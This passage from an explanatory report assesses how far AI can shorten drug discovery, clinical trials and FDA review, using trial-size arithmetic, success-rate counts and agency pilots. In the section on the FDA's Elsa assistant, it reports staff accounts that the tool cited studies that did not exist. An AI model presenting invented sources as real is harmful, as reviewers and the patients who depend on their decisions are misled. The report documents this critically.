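With a correlation of 0.4, screening ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14 to 21 percent. Increasing the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 23 percent without any extra screening. When the correlation is only 0.1, extra screening barely helps. The compounds that score highest on a poor test do so mostly because of properties that don't matter in patients, and a bigger search just finds more extreme cases.

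Scannell and Bosley suggest that a decline in how well early tests predict results in patients could explain much of Eroom's law. A test that predicts well tends to lead to good drugs. Once a disease has good drugs, companies have less reason to work on it, and they move to diseases for which their tests predict less well. The average test in use would then get worse even as each one became faster and cheaper. This hypothesis is hard to check because companies rarely measure how well an early test correlates with results in patients.

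The comparison also leaves out how hard each improvement is to make. Companies know how to screen ten times as many compounds, but nobody knows what it would cost to raise a correlation from 0.4 to 0.5, or whether money would be enough. The model shows that a better test would be valuable, but it doesn't show that AI can provide one.

AI could easily make a poor test faster without making it better. A program that perfectly predicted a laboratory test's results would correlate with patients' results only as well as the test itself does. A company could then screen far more compounds, but in most of the cases Scannell and Bosley examined, this helped less than using a more predictive test. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that data from poor biological models only increase the number of wrong answers per second. In the 2016 model, adding a second test can even lower the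 success rate if it closely matches the first but predicts patients' results poorly.

Improving the correlation probably requires more data about people. Daphne Koller, the founder of the AI drug company insitro, argues that AI has become good at designing molecules for a given target, but that researchers often choose the wrong target because they don't understand the disease. Her company depends on that view, but Shaywitz agrees that strong evidence linking a target to a disease substantially improves a drug's chances. He adds that researchers don't always need to understand the cause, because human genetics or a pattern that AI finds in patients' data could predict which drugs will work.

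### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved

As of October 2026, the American drug regulator, the FDA, had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to the drug industry. The most informative case so far is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to identify the drug's target and to design the molecule. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that this work, up to the choice of a candidate for preclinical tests, took 18 months, about half the usual time or less.

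In June 2025, Insilico published the results of a phase 2a trial, an early and usually small test of whether a drug works. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could forcefully breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to IntuitionLabs. This is encouraging because the disease normally gets worse, but the trial had only 71 patients, split between placebo and several doses, so a few unusual patients could have shifted any group's average. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug halts the disease or helps patients live longer. A phase 3 trial, in which Insilico treated the first patient in September 2026, should provide much better evidence.

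Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is further along. It beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, and Takeda planned to apply to the FDA within its financial year. But IntuitionLabs traces the drug to work that began around 2016 at Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, which used physics-based calculations of how strongly molecules bind. Researchers had already established that the drug's target mattered in psoriasis.

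Whether AI has a phase 3 success therefore depends on what counts as "AI-discovered". AI may have chosen the target, designed the molecule or only ranked compounds that chemists had thought of. It may also work at a different stage. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, mention a late-stage trial in which Moderna and Merck use AI to choose tumour targets for individual cancer patients.

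The right definition depends on the question. Unlike zasocitinib, rentosertib tests whether AI can find out which targets matter. Zasocitinib is relevant to whether computers can design better molecules, even if its designers used more physics than machine learning. It also beat an approved drug. That is a reason not to dismiss molecular design, because a better molecule for a known target can still be a better medicine.

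Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, has no clinical results. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 without having disclosed a drug candidate, according to BioSpace's *With tech backing, AI biotechs force biopharma into ‘fail-fast’ drug development*. The blog post *AI can now design drugs in seconds* says the company had aimed to start its first trials in late 2026. Other companies have had disappointing results. In September 2024, Recursion reported that its drug for a neurovascular condition was safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

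Recursion's result fits the first systematic count, which Jayatunga and colleagues at the consultancy BCG published in 2024. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman 2026) summarises the count: AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1 80 to 90 percent of the time, but passed phase 2 only about 40 percent of the time, which is close to the usual rate. Mint gives a historical average of 40 to 65 percent for phase 1. AI seems to have produced molecules that people tolerate better but that are no more likely to treat the disease.

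Researchers at a large cancer conference in 2026 presented a newer count of 117 "AI-enabled" drugs, from 63 companies, that had entered human trials. Of these, 60 had completed phase 1 and 8 had completed phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs. These figures count completed trials whether or not the drug succeeded, so 8 out of 117 suggests that most of the drugs are at an early stage, not that most fail.

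Eight results are far too few to measure a success rate. If the true rate were 30 percent, at least four of the eight would succeed about one time in five, so four successes would be only weak evidence of an improvement. Telling a success rate of 45 percent from one of 30 percent would take about 80 completed phase 2 trials by the usual statistical standards.

Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. Its analysis of roughly 100 AI-developed candidates, cited in *Must AI cure cancer?*, found an overall success rate of about 10 percent, compared with 6 percent historically, with better results in both phase 1 and phase 2. No AI-discovered drug has been through the whole process, so the 10 percent must combine results from the early phases with assumptions about the later ones.

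Comparing the success rate of AI drugs with the historical average can also mislead, because drugs aimed at well-understood targets succeed more often, whoever designs them. If AI companies prefer these targets, their success rate could beat the average even if AI had not improved any given drug's chance of working. A fair comparison would match each AI drug with a conventional one for a similar target and disease.

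So far AI has made discovery faster and produced more candidates, which are probably better tolerated, but it hasn't yet been shown to raise the chance that a drug works. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by Andreas Bender with Shaywitz and Scannell among the co-authors, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". In *Cash in as the pharmaceutical industry gets an AI boost*, Mene Pangalos, a former head of research at AstraZeneca, told Waight that the benefit was significant but still "incremental".

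### Crowded targets

In October 2026 Bruce Booth, a venture capitalist who invests in young drug companies, argued that AI will make the industry's productivity worse for three to five years before it improves (summarised by Pearlman). He says AI lets small teams design molecules that once needed a large research department. But the models learn from existing drugs and work best on familiar targets, so most of the new candidates will compete with drugs that other companies are already developing. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets.

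Booth expects these candidates to compete for safety testing, manufacturing expertise and trial patients, none of which AI has made more plentiful. He expects many of them to then lose to the treatment doctors already use. He compares this with a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey, which predicted that sequencing the human genome would flood companies with poorly understood targets and raise failure rates and costs. Booth believes in AI drug discovery over the longer term and accepts that patients may benefit if the best of many similar drugs wins, but his main concern is the return on investment.

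AI didn't start the crowding of drug candidates around the same targets. Shaywitz cites Koller's finding that 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs, accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairs in development in 2024. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell sharply. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* points out that annual approvals stayed at several dozen over that period. Formation Bio develops drugs, so it has an interest in calling development the bottleneck. Drugs that entered development recently may also still win approval. Even so, these figures give little reason to think that companies are short of candidates.

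Having many drugs for one target is also less valuable than it appears, because they will all fail if the target turns out not to matter in the disease. Even if it does matter, the first few good drugs help patients far more than the fiftieth.

Having more candidates could help if companies can identify the most promising ones, since the best of a large group are better than the best of a small one. Suppose hospitals can run 100 phase 2 trials a year, and 30 succeed. If AI triples the number of candidates, but the additional ones succeed only 20 percent of the time and companies choose among them all at random, successes fall to about 23. If companies can instead pick out candidates with a 45 percent chance of success, 45 of the 100 trials succeed.

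Booth's prediction therefore depends on predictive validity. In the screening table, testing ten times as many compounds raises the success rate by half when the correlation is 0.4, but hardly at all when it is 0.1. Extra candidates should ease congestion in the trial system where companies have good tests, but worsen it where they don't. Competition makes worse congestion more likely, because each company gains from getting its own drug into a trial even if a rival's drug has better prospects.

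K.Z. Szalay, in an essay for the OECD, doesn't expect AI to remove the need for clinical trials but thinks new drugs could fail less often in them. Tyrone Lam of the drug company GATC Health told BioSpace that technology investors want companies to find out early where a drug might fail. Stopping a bad drug before phase 2 frees a place in trials for another, even if nobody has found a better drug.

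Researchers can establish a test's predictive validity only by comparing its results with what later happens in patients, which takes years when a disease progresses slowly. Asimov Press argues that AI will also need detailed human data, especially from small early studies, before it can design better drugs. Better selection may therefore require more small trials at first and lead to fewer failures in large ones later.

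Companies also have a weak incentive to do this work. Shaywitz cites Scannell's point that a company can patent a new molecule and keep most of the profit, whereas a better test may help its competitors just as much. Disease charities and governments could pay for such tests, or companies could share the cost. Companies would also have to share data, including data on failed drugs. Steven Bulera of Charles River Laboratories, which runs preclinical studies for drug companies, says in Technology Networks' *Where AI Fits in the Future of Drug Development* that nobody is pooling the data, because companies fear losing their competitive advantage.

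## Why clinical trials take years and how far they can be shortened

Better selection would spare companies many failed trials, but they would still have to test every promising drug in people. Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies and sells health data. An older estimate cited by ASPE, a research office of the US health department, is 95 months for the clinical phase and 31 for the non-clinical phase. On those figures, drug development would be only 1.3 times as fast if the non-clinical phase took no time at all.

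In phase 1, researchers usually give rising doses to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 typically enrols one or a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. According to Asimov Press, early trials are mainly for learning how the drug and the disease behave, and phase 3 is mainly for confirming that the treatment works. The phases normally run in sequence because each phase's results determine the dose, the type of patient and the number of patients in the next.

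### Where the time goes

A company has to set up each trial, enrol patients, follow them, and then close the trial and analyse the data. The figures below for setting up American trials come from *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) plan to speed up early trials. IQVIA's latest enrolment figure comes from the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026), and the figures for gaps between trials come from IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025). The figure for closing a trial comes from a 2017 survey by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development.

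| Part | Typical length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first application to test in people | 380 days on average, from requesting an FDA meeting to applying | Paperwork and laboratory tests |
| Start-up | 30 days for FDA review, plus up to 13 months for ethics review and contracts | Paperwork |
| Enrolment | 16.3 months (2025) | Scarcity of patients |
| Follow-up | Days in some phase 1 trials, 3 to 5 years in phase 3 for osteoporosis | Biology |
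| Closing and analysis | About 5 weeks to finalise the data, then more for analysis and the report | Paperwork |
| Gaps between trials | 17 months in total per drug (2024) | Paperwork, decisions and funding |

Adding these figures together does not give the length of a real programme, because the first patients may finish their follow-up before the last ones join, and because a drug goes through several trials.

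The shortage of trial patients is also partly administrative. HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5 percent of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70 percent were willing to. Doctors have little time to find suitable trials, the hospitals that treat most patients often don't run any, and strict entry criteria exclude many willing people. For rare diseases, however, there may be only a few hundred suitable patients no matter how well the system works.

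Enrolment took 14.9 months in 2024, so it seems to have slowed by more than a month in a year. The rise may be smaller, because IQVIA earlier put the 2024 figure at 15.9 months. It also partly reflects a change in which trials companies ran. IQVIA's 2026 report found that cancer trials enrolled faster than before but made up a larger share of all trials. AI could therefore be speeding up enrolment within a field while the industry's median enrolment time rises.

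Regulators can also ask for fewer trials. In February 2026 the FDA moved from requiring two pivotal trials to generally accepting one with supporting evidence, according to BioSpace's *HHS debuts unprecedented initiative to restore American leadership in clinical trials*. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so the change probably does more to free up patients for other trials than to save time.

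### Do better medicines make trials shorter?

In early 2026, Amodei suggested that trials might take a year. He was talking with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Asimov Press replied that this confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. It argued that even if AI made success almost certain, every drug would still have to show a benefit on some measured outcome.

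The standard formula for the size of a trial shows that this separation is too sharp. In many cancer and heart trials, what counts is the number of events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The hazard ratio (HR) compares the rate of events on the new drug with the rate in the control group, so a ratio of 0.7 means that patients on the drug die at 70 percent of the control rate. With two equal groups,

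events needed ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)² ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 1.28 gives the trial 90 percent power, meaning a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The trial needs about 330 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.7, but only about 88 for a ratio of 0.5.

To convert the required number of deaths into months, suppose a cancer trial enrols 30 patients a month and ends once that many have died. Half of the patients are controls, whose median survival is 12 months.

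| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Patients enrolled by the end | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | 1,370 | 46 |
| 0.7 | 330 | 770 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 380 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 230 | 8 |

Highly effective drugs shorten trials a lot. Trial length falls less than the number of deaths needed to show that the drug works, because enrolling patients takes some months and fewer patients die on a better drug.

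But Amodei's argument depends on drugs with larger effects, and a higher success rate isn't enough. If AI could guarantee that a drug had a hazard ratio of 0.8, the company would no longer have to worry about failure, but a regulator that wanted proof would still have to wait for 844 deaths. Asimov Press is right about this kind of improvement. Even with a ratio of 0.5, the pivotal trial alone takes 13 months in this example, not counting start-up, analysis or the earlier phases.

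The advantage may also fade as medicines get better. Suppose the first good drug for a disease halves the death rate, and a later one cuts it to 40 percent of the untreated rate. A trial of the later drug against placebo would need only about 50 deaths to show that it works. If doctors can't ethically withhold the first drug, the trial has to compare the two drugs. The hazard ratio is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and the trial needs 844 deaths again. This is the "better than the Beatles" problem from the history of drug productivity, and AI would make it worse by improving the drugs that new ones have to beat.

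Companies also have to plan a trial before they know how well the drug works. They can let an independent committee review the results partway through and stop the trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. This saves time, but trials that stop early tend to overestimate the benefit, because a lucky run of results makes stopping more likely.

### Safety and slow diseases

A small trial can prove a large benefit but still provide little evidence about safety. The international guideline ICH E1, which the FDA and other regulators use, covers drugs that people will take for a long time for conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Testing such a drug therefore takes at least about a year, even if companies enroll every patient on the first day. Cancer drugs fall outside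 this guideline, so Amodei's forecast is more plausible for them.

Detecting rare harms requires more patients rather than a longer trial. Researchers need about 3,000 patients on the drug to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000. With 1,500 patients, they have the same chance of seeing one that affects about one in 500. In the 13-month cancer trial above, only about 190 patients take the drug, so a harm that affects one in 100 could easily be missed. Regulators can accept this risk when the disease is deadly and watch for harms after approval, but they have much less reason to accept it for a drug that healthy people might take for decades.

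Trials are harder still for diseases that develop slowly. Suppose one untreated person in 1,000 develops a disease each year, and a new drug halves the risk. Researchers would need about 117,000 person-years of follow-up to see 88 cases. They could follow 117,000 people for a year or 12,000 people for ten, but the larger trial would be enormously expensive and would work only if the drug acted quickly. People might have to take a drug against ageing for years before it changed their risk of dying.

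Asimov Press cites osteoporosis as a field where drug candidates are well chosen but trials are slow. Tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict the human response unusually well, and 83.7 percent of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. The trials have to wait for fractures, so they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

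This is good evidence that the cost of a trial matters even when the success rate is high. But the trials may not be the only deterrent. Osteoporosis already has effective, cheap drugs, which make a new drug's advantage harder to prove and also reduce its potential profit.

### Surrogate endpoints

Companies can avoid some of the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that the regulator accepts in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, tumour shrinkage can stand in for survival, and blood pressure for strokes. This is probably the most effective way to shorten follow-up, because it replaces a slow biological process with a faster one.

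Trial length also affects which drugs companies develop. A 2015 study of cancer research, cited by Asimov Press, found that surrogates supported about 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment, and the researchers attributed the difference to shorter trials, which leave companies more years of patent protection. If AI produces good candidates for every disease but some trials stay slow, investors will probably favour diseases with quick endpoints even more.

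A drug can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. The drugs would have passed a trial that measured only heartbeats, but in the results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

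In 2008 the FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the agency withdrew that approval in 2011.

AI may well find new surrogates, for instance in scans or combinations of blood proteins. But a pattern that predicts who will get worse doesn't necessarily show whether a drug helps, because the drug may change the pattern without changing the disease, or cause harm in some other way. To check this, researchers need data from trials that measured both the surrogate and the final outcome, preferably with several kinds of drug. They can reanalyse old trials if suitable ones exist. For a disease with no effective drugs, they may have to run a slow trial that measures the final outcome before they can establish the first surrogate.

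### What AI has shortened so far

The best evidence is on matching patients to trials. In a randomised trial at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, published in *JAMA* in 2025, staff screened about 4,500 possible participants for a heart failure study, half by hand and half with a language model that read the medical records. In the AI-assisted half, 35 patients enrolled, compared with 19 in the other half. The trial measured enrolment directly, but the numbers are small enough that the true gain could be well below the apparent 1.8-fold.

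If every trial enrolled patients 1.8 times as fast, the median enrollment time would fall from 16.3 months to about nine. Better matching alone is unlikely to achieve this, because some trials compete for the same patients, so faster enrollment in one may slow another, and patients still have to decide whether to take part. Better matching has the most potential where many suitable patients never hear about a trial, as seems to be the case in cancer.

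The evidence on using AI to choose trial sites and write documents consists mostly of company claims. The consultancy McKinsey says choosing sites with AI speeds up enrolment by 10 to 15 percent, which would save at most about two months on the median trial. Anthropic says Novo Nordisk used its Claude models to cut the time to write a clinical study report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if the ten minutes included all human checking, saving ten weeks on each of three successive reports would shorten a ten-year programme by only about 6 percent.

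AI can also reduce the number of patients a trial needs by forecasting how each one would do without the drug. These forecasts are often called digital twins or simulated controls. In the safest version, researchers still randomly assign some patients to a real control group. The analysis then adjusts for each patient's forecast, which removes some of the random variation between patients. If the correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes is r, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by about 25 percent, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only about 9 percent.

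In 2022, the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind from the company Unlearn for trials whose outcome is a continuous measurement, such as a symptom score. The endorsement supports the statistical method, but it isn't evidence that any trial has finished sooner. With this method, bad forecasts only mean losing the chance to enroll fewer patients. Replacing the whole control group with simulated patients would be much riskier, because any error in the forecasts would look like an effect of the drug.

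The US government wants to go further with SURPASS, a programme to combine simulated patients with shared control groups and continuous analysis. ARPA-H, the government's agency for ambitious health research, launched it in September 2026. Its goals include "reducing the need for large conventional control groups", according to BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials*. SURPASS has no results yet. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) gives 30 November as the deadline just for summaries of proposals.

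None of this is visible in industry-wide figures. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, even though programmes that used AI seemed to do better in some respects. But a drug that finished development in 2025 probably spent most of its development in trials designed before today's language models existed, so these figures would miss most of AI's effect even if it were large.

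### Is almost half of the time idle?

In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told reporters that 45 percent of the time between a phase 1 trial and the application for approval was "dead time". Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) describes this as time spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, said it might be possible to save as much as 20 to 40 percent of total trial time.

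If 45 percent of the time really were idle and the FDA could eliminate all of it, development up to the application would go 1.8 times as fast. However, the figure for idle time rests on Makary's own statements, and the three government documents discussed here don't include a calculation of it. The FDA press release of 28 April describes a "hiatus" between phases but doesn't give its length. The formal notice, FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), calls early trials a critical bottleneck but doesn't give the figure either. HHS's plan does contain a 45 percent figure, but it is the share of changes to trial protocols that were at least partly avoidable.

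His opinion article, *FDA commissioner*, defines the 45 percent as time when no clinical trial of the drug is in progress. During that time, a company may be analysing results, making larger batches of the drug, raising money or deciding whether to continue, and faster paperwork would help with only some of these.

IQVIA's data suggest a share much smaller than 45 percent. Gaps between trials added 17 months to a programme in 2024, about 15 percent of the median 9.3 years from phase 1 to approval, or 17 percent excluding a year for regulatory review. Removing the gaps entirely would make development about 1.2 times as fast. In testimony to the US Senate, Schiller cited an average of nine years from phase 1 to application, and 45 percent of that would be four years.

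The trends also conflict. Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* reports Makary's statement that dead time has grown from 25 to 35 and now 45 percent. In IQVIA's data, the gaps shrank from a peak of 32 months in 2022 to 17 in 2024, then grew by three months in 2025. Makary may be using an average that includes drugs that companies shelved for years, or counting the wait after the last trial. Until the FDA publishes its method, IQVIA's figure seems safer for estimating how much time faster administration could save in a typical programme.

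The FDA plans to reduce the gaps by looking at results while a trial is running. Normally, hospitals send data to the company, which analyses them and later reports to the agency. In a real-time trial, AI sends agreed signals about safety and benefit to FDA reviewers as the data come in. According to BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals*, this would "in theory" cut months between phases. AstraZeneca is testing the approach in a phase 2 trial for a type of lymphoma, and Amgen in an early trial for lung cancer. The FDA has received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, which shows that the data connection works but not yet that it leads to faster decisions.

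The proposed pilot is broader and would recruit companies with early-phase trials and test AI for tasks such as finding patients, raising doses, monitoring safety and deciding when to move from phase 1 to phase 2. In its April notice, the FDA was still asking how to design the pilot, including how to measure a reduction in the time between phases and what to compare the results with. It planned to choose participants in August. The agency had received nearly 200 comments by the end of June, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). Al-Faruque reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (2026) that companies and academics had asked the agency to explain its objectives and set specific metrics. A comparison with similar trials that didn't use AI would be especially useful, since companies that volunteer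 for a pilot may be faster than average anyway.

### Early trials in Australia and China

Comparing countries can show roughly how much of the delay in starting a trial is institutional, because the biology is the same everywhere. HHS reports that trials in Australia can begin less than 70 days after the company submits its final plan. China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks of applying. In the United States, the FDA's review takes 30 days, which HHS says is comparable to the time regulators take in the other two countries, but ethics review and contracts can then add up to 13 months.

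So most of the American delay comes before and after that review. HHS says that companies often run unnecessary tests because the FDA has not explained clearly what it needs, and that clearer requirements could save 6 to 12 months. When a trial without federal funding runs at many hospitals, each one may review the same document separately. Negotiating a budget with a hospital can take from a couple of weeks to several months.

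The comparison has some weaknesses. Thirteen months is an upper limit, while the Australian figure describes what the system allows. HHS cites a paper by Novotech, which sells trial services, for the Australian figures. Its claim that Chinese companies get from early discovery to an application 50 to 70 percent faster than the rest of the world also covers laboratory work, so it isn't evidence about regulation alone. HHS acknowledges that China's more flexible trials, which individual researchers can start, sacrifice some oversight and quality control. Australia is better evidence that a country can start trials quickly without giving up careful review.

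AI could draft contracts and ethics applications, but several hospitals would still review the same protocol unless the rules or the hospitals' habits changed. Cooley similarly argues that AI used within the FDA's existing framework can't remove delays caused by the regulatory process itself. In September, the FDA (2026) announced a separate pilot that pairs companies with research institutions and has the agency review parts of an application as they become ready. The pilot will start with only eight to ten pairs, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

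Matching Australia's start-up time would save the slowest American trials about a year, roughly a tenth of a ten-year programme. The faster start could matter more for how quickly researchers learn from early trials. Suppose a phase 1 trial takes 13 months to set up and six to run. If the set-up took two months, researchers would have human data after eight months instead of 19, and could complete two rounds of early trials in less time than one takes now. Each extra round would help AI developers who need patient data to improve their models.

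## Whether AI can speed regulatory review and certification

After the last trial, a company still needs a regulator's permission to sell its drug. The company prepares an application, the regulator reads it and reanalyses the data, the two sides exchange questions and answers, and the regulator decides. AI can help with much of this work when the evidence already exists, but it can't supply results from trials that haven't been run.

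| Part of the approval | What AI can do now | What still has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the application | Draft reports, check that figures and references agree | Missing trials or laboratory tests |
| Reading and analysis | Find and summarise documents, draw charts, write code | A judgement of how good the evidence is |
| Questions to the applicant | Spot likely gaps before filing, draft answers | New data, if the answer depends on them |
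| Decision | Set out the arguments | The decision itself, which officials still make |

The FDA aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications for new drugs within 10 months after a 60-day filing period ends. That is 12 months from the day the application arrives, compared with eight months for priority review, according to Pink Sheet's *User Fee Goal Dates*. Priority review is mainly for drugs that could be a significant improvement for a serious condition.

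Many applications need more than one round of review. Of those filed in fiscal year 2024, the FDA approved 76 percent of priority applications and 68 percent of standard ones in the first round, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*. If an application isn't approved, the company can resubmit it, and the FDA aims to answer within two or six months, depending on the resubmission's class, according to Regulatory Focus.

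Suppose each of the remaining 32 percent of standard applications took the company six months to fix and the FDA six months to review again. The average delay across all standard applications would be almost four months. AI that found every gap before filing could save some of that time, but probably not for a company that has to run another trial.

### Faster review without AI

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and committed to deadlines in return. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) found that the median time from first submission to approval was 26.6 months from 1980 until the 1992 law, and 9.9 months for drugs approved after another law in 2012. Those changes saved almost 17 months, which is longer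 than a standard review takes today.

The average number of new drugs approved per year also rose, from 23 in the first period to 45 in the last, so the agency didn't get faster just by handling fewer drugs.

The fees and deadlines probably didn't cause all of the fall in review times. The share of new drugs that used at least one special designation or faster pathway rose from 49 to 74 percent between the first and last periods, and a drug with priority review has a shorter deadline. Some of the fall may also have started before the fees. The review article *U.S. Food and Drug Administration* gives a median of 29 months in 1987 and 17 months within two years of the 1992 law. The speed of that drop is still good evidence that more staff and a deadline can greatly shorten a review.

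Companies paid for this through application fees, and the same article reports that the fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to almost $2.4 million in 2016. Even the 2016 fee is small compared with the cost of a pivotal trial, so companies have usually had good reason to pay it.

### Elsa and its successors

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, in June 2025. Makary, then the commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that work that once took two to three days now took six minutes (Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). Even if that is typical for the task, the effect on a whole review depends on how often the task comes up. If such tasks take 10 percent of a reviewer's time, doing them instantly makes the reviewer only 1.1 times as fast.

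Three employees soon said Elsa cited studies that did not exist, and the tool had no access to many of the documents reviewers needed, according to a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025). One employee told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*). Walsh, then the agency's AI chief, acknowledged the problem. A month earlier, FDA officials had said they had taken critical steps to stop Elsa from making things up, Regulatory Focus reported.

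Elsa seems to have been more reliable when people gave it the documents. A reviewer who spoke to Al-Faruque uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them and compared them with technical standards. The reviewer checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes. This is one person's experience, but it makes sense, because a model is less likely to make up an answer when the documents contain it.

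The FDA released the current version, Elsa 4.0, in May (FDA, 2026). It connects to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. The FDA has also replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, according to Athni (2026). Because of these changes, the errors from 2025 are weak evidence of how often Elsa is wrong now. The FDA says experts verify Elsa's inputs and outputs, but its announcement gives no error rate.

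HALO addresses what may be the most promising part of the work to automate. FDA officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, past decisions and applications (Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). If AI made this gathering ten times faster and nothing else changed, each reviewer could do 1.8 times as much work. Making it instant would raise that only to 2 times.

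But at the same conference, Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, warned that AI doesn't weigh the quality of evidence. It may report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three found it safe, without accounting for the three being much better studies. It can also give different answers to the same question, which is a problem for an agency that may have to defend its reasoning in court.

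Most of the measured savings come from work other than review. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* reports an official's statement that AI made the handling of public records requests about 85 percent more efficient. It also cites the health secretary's claim that over 90 percent of FDA reviewers use AI tools, but that figure measures use, not time saved. The FDA already reports changes in the average staff hours needed to review each type of application. A fall in those hours after 2025, without a rise in errors, would be much better evidence that AI saves review time.

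Fewer hours of work also wouldn't necessarily lead to an earlier decision. The current deadlines apply until September 2027, and reviewers who finish one application early may turn to the next. The companies and the FDA renegotiate the deadlines every five years, so they could agree to shorter ones if AI proves useful.

For now, the time saved may mostly make up for missing staff. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May, as Athni notes. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency was still short-staffed. The AI programme has also lost its leaders. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left by July, and it was unclear who was in charge of AI across the agency (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

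### Decisions in one or two months

The FDA tried a more direct way to shorten reviews in June 2025. It offered national priority vouchers and promised a decision within one to two months for drugs that served national goals such as meeting an urgent medical need, lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States.

Nine months into its priority voucher program, the FDA had approved four products, all within two months, and rejected one, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. But the four included a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and a version of an antibiotic that the FDA had first approved in 2002. Reviewers already know a lot about such products, so these approval times are weak evidence of how long an entirely new drug needs.

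By November 2026, the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual (Wingrove and Abutaleb, in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*). The later approvals included a pancreatic cancer drug and a cholesterol pill. These results are more impressive, but the agency chose the drugs, which may have had unusually clear evidence.

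The two-month figure also leaves out any review done before the clock starts. The FDA asked voucher holders to submit their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so reviewers could begin early. This is a sensible way to save time, since those documents are often ready before the final trial results, but it changes the order of the work and doesn't require AI.

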